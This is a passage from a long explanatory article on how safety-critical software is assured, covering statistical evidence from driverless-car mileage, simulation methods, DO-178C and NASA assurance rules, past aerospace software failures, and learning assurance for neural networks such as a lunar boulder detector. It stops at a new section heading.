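These numbers are large enough to show a difference in injuries, including serious ones. With three observed crashes, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still far below 58.

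The comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. The fleet also hasn't yet driven quite enough miles. At one fatal failure per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.7 over the same distance, and about 7% of the time they would have none by chance. Even if Waymo's cars had no fatal failures, the evidence that they do better than human drivers would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence.

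Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is also difficult because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to allow for this, but has no similar correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The human figures exclude motorways, so the results apply to city streets.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Researchers judged from the crash descriptions which ones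 a person would have reported. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so nobody could calculate their crash rates. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its findings to the vehicles it examined.

Even Waymo's mileage is small by aviation standards. At an average of 20 miles an hour, it amounts to about 14 million hours. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 220 times as many hours, without a failure. Waymo can show that its cars are safer than human drivers because human drivers crash often enough to give a measurable rate.

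A fleet's average can also hide a weakness. Suppose a camera system misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain, and only 1% of its encounters happen in heavy rain. Its average miss rate is only about 0.15%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in, into separate situations and estimates a failure probability for each. On a commonly used image detector, this exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had concealed. The method needs enough observations of each situation. By the rule of three, 3,000 failure-free encounters support an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall failure probability, but if only 30 of them were in heavy rain, the limit for rain is about 10%.

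### Why a single spacecraft cannot borrow this evidence

A lander may fly only once, so its operator cannot learn from thousands of earlier landings. A company with many identical satellites can launch a few and watch them before launching more. A rover operator can also begin with short drives on flat ground. But neither approach helps with a landing or an engine burn that has to work the first time.

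Long missions can also expose software faults that appear only after extended operation. Adding up the hours of many copies can miss these faults, just as it can miss hardware wear-out. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on the next leap day. Similarly, a 16-bit counter can work 65,535 times and fail on the next count.

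Daniels and Tudor point out that software updates also weaken earlier evidence, unless the developer can justify keeping the old results. If a spacecraft receives new guidance software shortly before landing, its years of successful cruising may provide little evidence that the new version is reliable. Even unchanged software may face new conditions, as the software in Ariane 4's inertial units did when it was reused on Ariane 5.

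*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much earlier success is worth when a driverless car moves to new conditions. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident in the car and has good, but not complete, reason to think the new conditions are no harder. Without any earlier experience, 200 failure-free driving scenarios in the new conditions give a conservative confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to 89.9%. The benefit then levels off, because further success in the old conditions cannot remove doubt about whether the new ones are similar.

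### Accelerated simulation

Simulation can supply trials that a one-off mission lacks, but most runs in an ordinary simulation are uneventful. Suppose one landing in 10,000 meets a dust storm, and the lander crashes in 1% of storms but never in calm weather. The failure probability is then one in a million, so engineers would need about 100 million random runs to see 100 crashes.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common, then corrects for having done so. In this example, the engineers could simulate a storm in half of the runs. Storms are then 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash in a storm counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have storms and 100 of those end in a crash. The estimate is

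100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million

This is the right answer, with the same number of crashes to measure it by and 5,000 times fewer runs.

The correction uses the assumed frequency of storms. If storms actually occur on one landing in 1,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. An error in the simulated lander has a similar effect. If dust blinds the real lander's altimeter in 10% of storms but the simulator leaves this out, the estimate may again be about ten times too low.

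The engineers also have to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. By the rule of three, the 10,000 calm runs without a crash show only that calm landings fail less than 0.03% of the time, a limit 300 times the estimated failure probability for all landings. If an unknown fault causes a crash in one calm landing in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that it will not cause one in any of these runs, although it makes the true failure probability 11 times the estimate. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only if other evidence shows that calm landings are safe.

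Adaptive stress testing uses many simulation runs to search automatically for the most likely sequence of events that leads to an accident. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts of wind and sensor errors, and receives a reward for making the system fail. It gets a larger reward if the disturbances are likely to occur in reality, and usually a partial one for bringing the system closer to failure. Engineers have used this method on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

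Suppose a lander faces one of 100 equally likely disturbances at each of three moments, and only one of the million possible sequences makes it crash. Random simulation would take a million runs on average to find that sequence. If each harmful disturbance visibly reduces the lander's remaining fuel, a search algorithm can find them one at a time, in at most 300 runs. If nothing looks wrong until the crash, the algorithm may do no better than random simulation.

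Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not measure how often they occur. The sequence in the example has a probability of one in a million, but the algorithm may have missed others, so this is only a lower limit on the failure probability. If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the algorithm may have missed them.

An inaccurate simulator does less harm when engineers use it to find failures than when they use it to estimate a very low failure rate. They can examine a simulated crash, repeat it with real hardware and discard it if it could not happen in reality. They cannot check an estimate of one failure in a million landings in a similar way, because that would take the millions of real landings that the simulation was meant to replace.

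## How is conventional flight software checked when testing cannot show the target?

Nobody can run a flight control program long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation and space authorities set an assurance level instead of asking developers for a measured failure rate. The more severe a failure would be, the higher the level and the more rigorously developers must build and check the software. At the highest level, they must write down every requirement, trace it through the design, code and tests, and have people who did not write the software check much of the work.

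### Assurance levels in place of failure rates

The aviation standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, it consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer has met them. The number of objectives depends on the worst failure the software could cause. The following totals come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

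| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

NASA does something similar with its software classes. Its software engineering rules (NPR 7150.2D) set out what a project must do, and its software assurance standard (NASA-STD-8739.8B) sets out how other staff must check the work. Some rules apply to the developer rather than the program, such as the rule that NASA buys software for crewed spacecraft only from organisations rated at least level 3 under CMMI, a scheme that grades how well an organisation manages development.

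A project can drop or change a rule if the responsible authorities agree. If the change could endanger people, NASA also requires formal agreement from those who would take the risk or from their representative.

### One requirement from hazard to test

Suppose a crewed lander must shut down its engine when its legs touch the ground. Engineers start with the hazard that the engine stops too high above the surface and the crew die in the fall. Assurance staff confirm that the hazard report includes every known way the software could cause this, whether by acting, failing to act or acting wrongly. The software is safety-critical because it controls the engine.

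The engineers then write a requirement that the software may shut down the engine only if the lander is below 10 metres and either the legs have registered contact twice in a row or the crew has commanded a shutdown. Developers of airliner software write similar requirements under DO-178C. According to *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, these requirements should also cover timing, failure detection and any safety functions the aircraft's designers have assigned to the software.

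NASA requires twelve protective features in safety-critical software, and several affect the lander's design. The software must start in a known safe state, check its inputs and reject commands that would be dangerous out of sequence. The crew must take two separate actions to override it, such as arming a switch and then pressing it. The design must also isolate the shutdown function from less important software, so that a fault in the cabin lighting program, for instance, cannot alter that function's data.

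Once programmers have written the code, assurance staff check it against the twelve features at each inspection and major review. They also confirm that someone has tested safety-critical values stored separately from the code, such as the 10-metre limit.

Throughout the project, engineers keep records that link the hazard, requirement, design, code and tests in both directions. If someone later raises the limit to 15 metres, the links show which tests to repeat and which hazard report to reconsider. They can also reveal a requirement that nobody has tested, or code that no requirement calls for.

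### Code coverage and complexity

Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Running every line once is a weak standard, because one line may contain a decision that depends on several conditions. For safety-critical software, NASA requires full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as DO-178C does at level A. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

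The lander's decision has three conditions:

low and (contact or command)

Four tests are enough for full coverage.

| Test | Below 10 metres | Legs report contact | Crew commands shutdown | Engine shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, so they show that altitude affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for leg contact, and tests 3 and 4 for the crew's command. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but MC/DC needs only four tests. For a decision with 20 conditions, it needs about 21 tests instead of about a million.

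Full coverage does not prove that the decision is right. Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets:

(low and contact) or command

The same four tests still pass and achieve full MC/DC, but the crew's command now shuts down the engine at any altitude. To find the fault, someone has to try that command above 10 metres. Testers who work from the requirement are more likely to do this than testers who aim only for full coverage.

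Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the jolt of the unfolding legs made the sensors report a touchdown, and the software stored that signal and shut down the engine about 40 metres above the ground. Testers could have covered every decision in the program without noticing that it lacked an instruction to discard the early signal.

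NASA also limits safety-critical components to a cyclomatic complexity of 15. This is the number of independent paths through the code, which in simple cases equals the number of two-way branches plus one. A component with 14 such branches in a row just meets the limit, though it may have up to 16,384 routes from start to finish. The limit makes components easier to understand and test. Developers can meet it by splitting a component into simpler ones, but some of the complexity then moves into the connections between them.

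### Independent verification and validation

A developer who misreads a requirement may repeat the mistake in both the code and its tests. NASA therefore recommends that someone else design and run the coverage tests. For its most important missions, NASA also requires independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate organisation examines the software.

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* lists the missions whose software must be independently verified and validated. They include all crewed missions, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects that carry significant radioactive material. Projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion need it if their payload is in risk class A or B, as do cheaper ones with high priority. NASA's mission directorates can select others.

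NASA's IV&V Facility does this work unless the agency approves another provider. The reviewers must not have helped develop the software. They report to different managers and have a separate budget, so a project manager who is short of time or money cannot simply cancel an awkward analysis.

The reviewers start no later than the review of the system's requirements, when mistakes are still easy to correct. They examine whether the software will do what it should, whether it might do anything it should not, and how it will respond to faults. On the example lander, they could ask what happens if the legs signal contact too early, even if no written requirement mentions this. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program used American units and another used metric ones, and it partly blames a lack of thorough independent validation for the loss.

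IV&V reviewers concentrate on the software that poses the greatest risk, and many low-cost missions have no IV&V. If a mission needs IV&V and NASA cannot fund it, the project has to pay for it or obtain a waiver.

### Does a careful process make software reliable?

The main argument that the standard works is aviation's safety record. Holloway (2015) points out in *Explicate '78* that compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, was the main way to get airliner software approved for about two decades. Airliners came to depend heavily on software during that time, yet fatal accidents remained rare.

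The few serious failures also suggest what the process does well. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classifies 55 serious incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. Only three entries concern airliners in service with airlines:

- In 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down after a sensor unit sent false spikes in its data, and 12 people suffered serious injuries.
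- In 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 crashed on landing because its thrust reversers would not deploy until both main landing gears were compressed. Five of the eight crew members died.
- In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

Prokop judges that in each case the software lacked code for an unforeseen situation, and that none was an ordinary programming mistake. One would expect this if the process is good at making programs match their requirements but worse at finding wrong or missing requirements. But three entries are weak evidence, and the list includes only incidents that NASA's teams could find with credible documentation.

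Even a perfect record would not confirm that flight software meets aviation's strictest limit. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 100 million hours in 30 years. If its software never caused a catastrophe in that time, the rate of catastrophic failures could still, by the rule of three, be as high as three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit for one catastrophic condition. Pilots, backup systems and cautious design changes also contribute to aviation's safety, and the record cannot separate their effects from those of the software process.

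There is only weak evidence that software developed to a higher level fails less often, partly because programs at the top levels fail too rarely to compare. Aviation's limit for catastrophic conditions (level A) is a hundred times stricter than its limit for hazardous ones (level B), but level A has only two more objectives. Level A also requires independent checks on more of the objectives, so the difference in effort is larger than two objectives would suggest. Still, nobody can calculate from these differences that level A software fails a hundred times less often, and DO-178C states that a level does not imply a failure rate.

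*Software Safety Arguments* cites evidence that software developed under a process-based standard may not always reach the required level of assurance. It proposes that developers instead present evidence about the product in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DO-178C contains such an argument only implicitly, and Holloway tries to reconstruct it. An explicit argument lets a reviewer challenge a weak step, such as an assumption that testers have tried every dangerous sensor input, but it does not produce a measured failure rate.

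### Three failures in flight

The fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had already passed a review. According to the inquiry board led by Lions, the developers had examined seven number conversions that could overflow and protected only four, to save processor time. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed physical limits or a large margin made an overflow impossible. A conversion contains no decision, so a test at Ariane 4's speeds could have covered that code fully without revealing the overflow. NASA now requires projects to verify and validate reused software as thoroughly as new software.

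In December 2019, Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first test flight. The capsule had read the wrong time from its rocket, so its mission clock was off by about 11 hours. After separation, it behaved as if it were in a different phase of the flight, and its thrusters used so much fuel that it could no longer reach the station. During the flight, engineers found and corrected a second fault that could have made the discarded service module hit the capsule. Boeing had tested the mission in separate sections instead of simulating it from launch to docking. Such tests can miss a fault that begins in one section and causes damage in the next. Prokop lists a programme delay of several years among the consequences.

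The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander in April 2023 because the software rejected a correct measurement. As the lander crossed the rim of a lunar crater, the altitude measured by its radar jumped by about 3 kilometres. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the radar. The lander was still about 5 kilometres up when the software estimated that it had reached the surface. It continued its slow descent until it ran out of fuel and fell. The company had changed the landing site late in the project, and its simulations did not represent the new terrain well enough. The check that rejected the radar data would have been useful if the radar had broken, so more checks of this kind would not have solved the problem without more realistic tests.

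Only Starliner flew under a NASA contract, so these cases cannot show how well NASA's rules work. But in all three, the software ran as programmed in a situation its developers had not tested.

### What usually goes wrong

Prokop's study distinguishes software that produces wrong output from software that falls silent, meaning it stops or responds far too late. A watchdog timer can detect a silent computer because it raises an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive. Wrong output is harder to detect because the computer otherwise appears to work normally.

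| What the software did | Incidents | Incidents in which a restart would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Produced wrong output | 47 | 1 |
| Fell silent | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 4 |

A restart would have cleared the error behind only one of the wrong outputs, which came from an American Patriot missile battery in 1991. Its timing error grew the longer the software ran, and the battery failed to intercept an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers.

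The error began in the code or logic in 58% of the incidents, in stored data in 16%, in sensor input in 15% and in commands in 11%. One data error caused the Gemini 5 capsule to land 130 kilometres short in 1965. A programmer had entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees per day instead of 360.98 (Prokop, 2022, *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*).

Extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. When F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line in 2007, for example, they lost their navigation and communications. Prokop questions whether anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that realistic tests might have been a better way to find the fault. Only 18% of the incidents were ordinary programming or computer science errors, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

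These percentages are not failure rates, because the study does not count flights without an incident. It may also understate how often a restart helps, since a computer that crashes and restarts harmlessly is unlikely to cause a serious incident. The judgements about missing code were also made with hindsight.

Engineers also record failures that could happen but may never have occurred. For a review published in April 2026, NASA used generative AI to extract every hazard involving software from a database shared by several programmes, including the Orion capsule and the SLS rocket. It lists these as the top ten:

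1. Wrong outputs from flight computers
2. Wrong position or attitude data from navigation units
3. Wrong rotation data from gyroscopes
4. Lost or corrupted flight computer outputs
5. Lost or corrupted guidance and navigation data
6. Commands sent to the wrong device or at the wrong time
7. Defects in requirements, design or code
8. Faults that spread between programs meant to be separate
9. Wrong or corrupted configuration files
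10. Common-cause failures of identical software in redundant units

The review gives no counts, so it does not show how much more important the first hazard is than the tenth. The categories also overlap, because a wrong configuration file can cause a wrong flight computer output. Like Prokop's incidents, most of the hazards involve wrong data or commands rather than software that stops. NASA considers many of them potentially catastrophic, even when it thinks they are unlikely.

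### Dissimilar backup software

In its rules for crewed spacecraft, NASA accepts that developers can hardly ever prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour (Prokop, 2024). It therefore requires the spacecraft to be able to limit the harm if such behaviour occurs. One way is to carry dissimilar backup software, a separately developed program that can take over from the main one.

The Orion capsule, which carries astronauts on NASA's Artemis missions, has such a backup, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*. Its main software has over 750,000 lines of code and runs on four identical computer modules. If one module detects a mismatch, it stops sending commands, restarts and rejoins the others within 22 seconds. This protects against radiation and broken parts, but a design fault in the shared software could disable all four modules. Orion therefore carries a different type of computer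 with independently developed software. If all four modules fail in orbit or during descent, the backup can take over and complete an engine burn or re-entry by itself.

However, comparing the four modules' outputs will not reveal an error that all four share. The crew, ground controllers or a separate monitor must notice it before a backup can help. Orion's crew can also take manual control at any time.

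According to NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a backup should be simpler than the main software and differ from it, especially in its requirements and tests. Two teams working from the same incomplete requirements may leave out the same code. For instance, if ispace had given a second team the same assumptions about the terrain, that team's software might also have rejected the radar's readings.

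NASA's 2026 review also suggests considering different compilers and operating systems. Prokop's study gives this less support, because none of its 55 incidents came from a compiler or operating system. If those incidents are representative, the rule of three implies that these tools could still cause up to about 5% of similar incidents.

Developers cannot reliably measure how much protection a backup provides. DO-178C, as quoted by Prokop (2022), calls the degree of dissimilarity "not usually measurable", and in the experiments described earlier, separately written programs often failed together. Developers therefore usually add a dissimilar program after they have met all the objectives for the main software. DO-178C does allow less verification if a safety assessment shows that the possible loss of function is acceptable.

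A backup can also create new failures. Suppose the main software fails dangerously on one mission in 10,000 and a backup saves nine out of ten of those missions. The risk falls to one in 100,000. But if the backup also takes over needlessly on one mission in 1,000, and one in ten of those takeovers ends in disaster, it adds a risk of one in 10,000. The spacecraft is then slightly less safe than it would be with no backup. In 1981, NASA had to postpone the first Space Shuttle flight, which was crewed, because the backup computer could not synchronise with the main ones.

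## What changes when the component is learned from data?

Assurance of conventional flight software relies on people having written the program, so that someone can explain what each part does. A neural network that recognises boulders is instead trained by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. The result may work well even though no engineer can explain it line by line. Regulators are therefore developing a separate process, learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data, though most of its rules are still drafts.

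### Which conventional checks stop working?

Suppose the crewed lander from the earlier example also carries a network that finds boulders in camera images so that the guidance software can steer around them. Engineers can write a requirement for it, such as detecting every boulder taller than 30 centimetres, but they cannot trace that requirement to any line of code. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that would be the same in a network for recognising cats. What the network detects depends on its weights, perhaps a million numbers set by training, and none of them stands for a height of 30 centimetres. If the limit later rises to 50 centimetres, the engineers cannot look up which weights to change, so they have to relabel the images and retrain the network.

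Code coverage also loses most of its value. A network performs the same calculations on every image, so one test image runs almost every line, and a few more cover the simple decisions, such as replacing negative values with zero. The same images would give much the same coverage on an untrained network with random weights. According to NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, in the agency's software engineering handbook, traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and developers need to show instead that each component of a network affects its outputs. This check can find components that have no effect, but it can't detect those that affect the outputs incorrectly.

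Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down the rules for a task. NASA advises using it only in that case or when the problem is inherently statistical. The training examples then partly define what the system should do, as written requirements do in conventional software. If labelers mark boulders in shadow as safe ground, the network will probably learn to ignore them, whatever height the requirement specifies. Wrong labels have the same effect as a wrong requirement, and a code review will not find them. NASA therefore wants projects to treat the data as safety-critical if the system is, and to archive every version of the data together with the weights.

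Failure limits change too. Conventional flight software gets an assurance level but no numerical limit on its failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both for learned components. As with conventional software, the uncertainty lies in which inputs will arrive, so Pai defines a network's probability of failure as

probability of failure = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

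where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs.

### The steps of learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described learning assurance in a 2021 draft. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on new data in operation. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data and training the network, which makes the diagram a W.

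**Operational design domain.** Developers first state the conditions in which the network has to work. ECSS suggests giving a range for each numerical condition and a list of valid values for the others. For the boulder detector, the domain might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Altitude | 100 to 1,000 metres |
| Height of the Sun above the horizon | 2 to 60 degrees |
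| Tilt of the camera | up to 15 degrees |
| Terrain | plains, highlands, crater rims |
| Lens | clean or lightly dusty |

Pai adds that developers need to know how often each condition occurs, because the probability of failure depends on it.

A stated domain partly replaces the missing links between requirements and code. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check whether it arose in conditions the developers had declared. This is much weaker evidence, since a network can be wrong about an image well inside its domain. EASA also gives developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the network, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for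 AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

**Data requirements and completeness.** The data have to represent the whole domain, which becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. If developers divide each of five conditions into four ranges, they get 1,024 combinations. Ten conditions give about a million combinations, and 100 images of each would make about 100 million images. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to include, and ECSS advises them to cover the worst cases and the extremes of the domain.

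Real images are rarely available before a space mission has flown, so developers combine several kinds of data, each with its own weakness. The following comparison draws on ECSS:

| Kind of data | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Real data from space | Scarce, often with gaps or without labels |
| Simulated data | May differ from reality in ways that are hard to measure |
| Altered copies of real data | Can introduce bias |
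| Laboratory data from real equipment | Slow to collect, and may lack the light and temperatures of space |

NASA warns that simulated data add a second layer of approximation, because the network approximates a simulator that approximates the Moon. Errors can accumulate, and developers may forget which assumptions are built into the simulator. For instance, if the simulator draws every boulder with a sharp shadow, the network may rely on sharp shadows.

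ECSS mentions a possible formal review of the data before the project chooses a type of network. Reviewers look for missing values, duplicate values and bias, and check that the project knows where the data came from and can protect them from corruption.

**Training.** Developers split the data into three parts, one to train the network, one to tune its settings and one to test the final version. ECSS describes a split of 80%, 10% and 10% as common for fewer than 10,000 examples, and 98%, 1% and 1% as appropriate for more than a million. These splits suit ordinary machine learning better than strict safety targets. With 10,000 images, the test set has 1,000, and by the rule of three, a test without errors shows only that the error rate is below 0.3%. With a million images, the test set has 10,000, which lowers the limit to 0.03%. Showing that the error rate is below the 1 in 27,000 from the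 capsule example would take 81,000 test images without an error.

Because training is partly random, a second run on the same data can produce a different network. ECSS advises recording every data split so that others can reproduce the process.

**Evaluation on independent data.** The test data must not influence the network in any way, and ECSS advises using them only once. If 20 networks all have a true error rate of 1% and make their errors independently, the best of them will typically make only about five errors on 1,000 test images. A developer who picks that network and reports its score will claim an error rate of about 0.5%.

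Information can also leak from the training data into the test data. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the developer splits them at random between the training and test sets, almost every test image will have a near-copy in the training set. Splitting the data by flight or by landing site avoids this. NASA also wants developers to validate the network with data from outside both sets.

**Robustness.** In ECSS usage, a robust network still performs its function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, and it gives equivalent outputs for nearly identical inputs. Testers can add noise, blur or dead pixels to an image and check whether the network still finds the boulder, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. In an image of a million pixels, leaving each pixel unchanged or making it one step brighter or darker gives 3 to the power of 1,000,000 variants. This is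 one reason engineers try to prove robustness mathematically.

Pai regards many robustness failures as the result of an incomplete domain. If dust on the lens is likely, dusty images belong in the domain, and the errors they cause count towards the network's total. If the network is allowed to miss 10% of images, 2 percentage points of that allowance could then cover misses on dusty or blurred images, and the other 8 could cover misses on the rest.

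EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, to find concrete ways for applicants to satisfy learning assurance requirements. The project examined the three steps for which conventional software offers the least precedent: representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness.

### Moving a network to flight hardware

Developers usually train a network on large computers with 32-bit numbers, then convert it for a smaller flight processor, often with 8-bit numbers. Because the conversion changes the network, ECSS distinguishes the trained model from the version adapted to the target computer, and its definition of verification includes confirming that the software's outputs are consistent with the trained model's.

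Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the flight version stores them as whole numbers from −127 to 127. Each weight can then be wrong by up to about 0.004. If a neuron adds up 1,000 weighted inputs of size 1, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.07. If every error had the same sign and the maximum size, the sum would change by 3.9. A small change affects the answer only when the network is close to its boundary between "boulder" and "no boulder", so average accuracy may stay the same while some answers change. Two versions that are both 99% accurate can disagree on up to 2% of images. Developers therefore need to compare the versions image by image and repeat the safety tests on the flight processor.

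In space, radiation can also flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. The damage depends on which bit it is. A weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format would change as follows:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The last change could outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the 8-bit version, even the worst bit flip changes a weight by only about 1. Lower precision therefore limits the damage from a single flip, but it adds small errors everywhere.

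A network of ten million 8-bit weights occupies 80 million bits. If each bit flips on average once in ten billion hours, radiation will alter a weight about every five days. A flipped bit in a weight affects every later output until the computer restores the correct value, whereas one in an image lasts only until the next image. Damage to ordinary program code can crash the computer, which a watchdog timer will detect. A network with a damaged weight usually keeps producing outputs in the right format and on time, so the timer doesn't detect the damage.

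Bit flips are random hardware faults, so the usual protections work against them: error-correcting memory, voting among several computers, and regular comparison of the weights with a protected copy. A lander could run this comparison just before its descent. Developers can also flip bits deliberately to measure the effect. Testing every bit in this network on 1,000 images would take 80 billion runs, so they would have to test a sample.

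### From a system target to a target for the network

A safety assessment might permit one missed warning in 5,000, but a network's developers need to know how many images it may misread. Pai shows how to convert the first target into the second for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a network to detect "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and warns the pilots if they taxi towards a restricted area.

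The pilots also watch for signs, so a malfunction of the warning counts as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause the malfunction, and give each part a share of the permitted risk. The learned component is allowed to miss a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two such signs, so the limit for each taxi operation is 2 in 10,000.

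The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the system must detect the sign within 85 metres, the pilots need three seconds to react, and braking takes about 20 metres. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds to recognise the sign, during which the network processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss on each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

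P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 1 in 5,000 when p is about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai sets the target for the network at 10%, which makes P about 1 in 20,000.

The number of detections the system requires has a large effect:

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image |
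|---|---|
| 5 | about 17% |
| 6 | about 12% |
| 7 | about 8% |

An earlier study of the same system required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. By Pai's formula, that design would miss a sign about 4 times in 10,000, twice the limit. Requiring fewer detections lets a network with a higher miss rate meet the limit, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave false alarms and misread signs for later work.

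If the system relied on a single image, the network could miss only 0.02% of signs. Using 12 images raises the permitted miss rate per image about 620 times, but this calculation wrongly assumes that the misses are independent. The camera takes all 12 images in about a second, so glare or a dirty sign can spoil every one. If the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 10% per image means that the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

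Pai recognises the problem and argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements, but not when they verify them. This is reasonable only if testers check the limit of 1 in 5,000 itself, with realistic sequences of images, because a network can meet the 10% target and still fail as part of the system. By the rule of three, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss.

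That is feasible for a minor failure. If missing a sign were hazardous and the limit were one miss in 10 million approaches, the formula would tighten the target per image only from 12.4% to about 4%, which many networks could meet. Testers would still need 30 million approaches to check the result. The method gives developers a sensible first target, but it doesn't replace the long tests it seems to avoid.

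### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far a network's true error rate can differ from its error rate on a set of data. For a finished network and n independent test examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and δ is the chance that the real difference is larger. Pai wants the sign detector's measured miss rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of being wrong. This takes 26,393 independent images. Twelve nearly identical pictures of one sign do not count as twelve, so the testers may need almost as many separate approaches.

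The formula becomes far less useful when the permitted error rate is low. The next table compares it with the rule of three at 95% confidence, for a test with no errors.

| Error rate to rule out | Examples by Hoeffding's inequality | Examples by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | 30 |
| 1% | 18,400 | 300 |
| 1 in 27,000 | 1.3 billion | 81,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.8 trillion | 3 million |

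Making the limit ten times stricter requires 100 times as many examples under Hoeffding's inequality, but only ten times as many under the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must hold for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where test results vary most. Pai calls its sample size a pessimistic worst case and suggests that other methods could give smaller ones.

Bounds from the training data are usually much looser still. Pai suggests using the same formula for training data, but strictly it applies only to data that had no influence on the network. Training selects one network out of a huge number, and the one it selects may fit the training data partly by luck. To allow for this, a simple bound adds the logarithm of N, the number of networks that training could have produced:

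ε = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

A network with a million 8-bit weights has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, ε is 1.67. The bound guarantees only that the true error rate is no more than 167 percentage points above the training error rate, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing ε to 1.2 percentage points would take about 19 billion images. Trained networks often do far better on new data than the bound guarantees, but developers need separate test data to show that a network does.

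### When conditions shift

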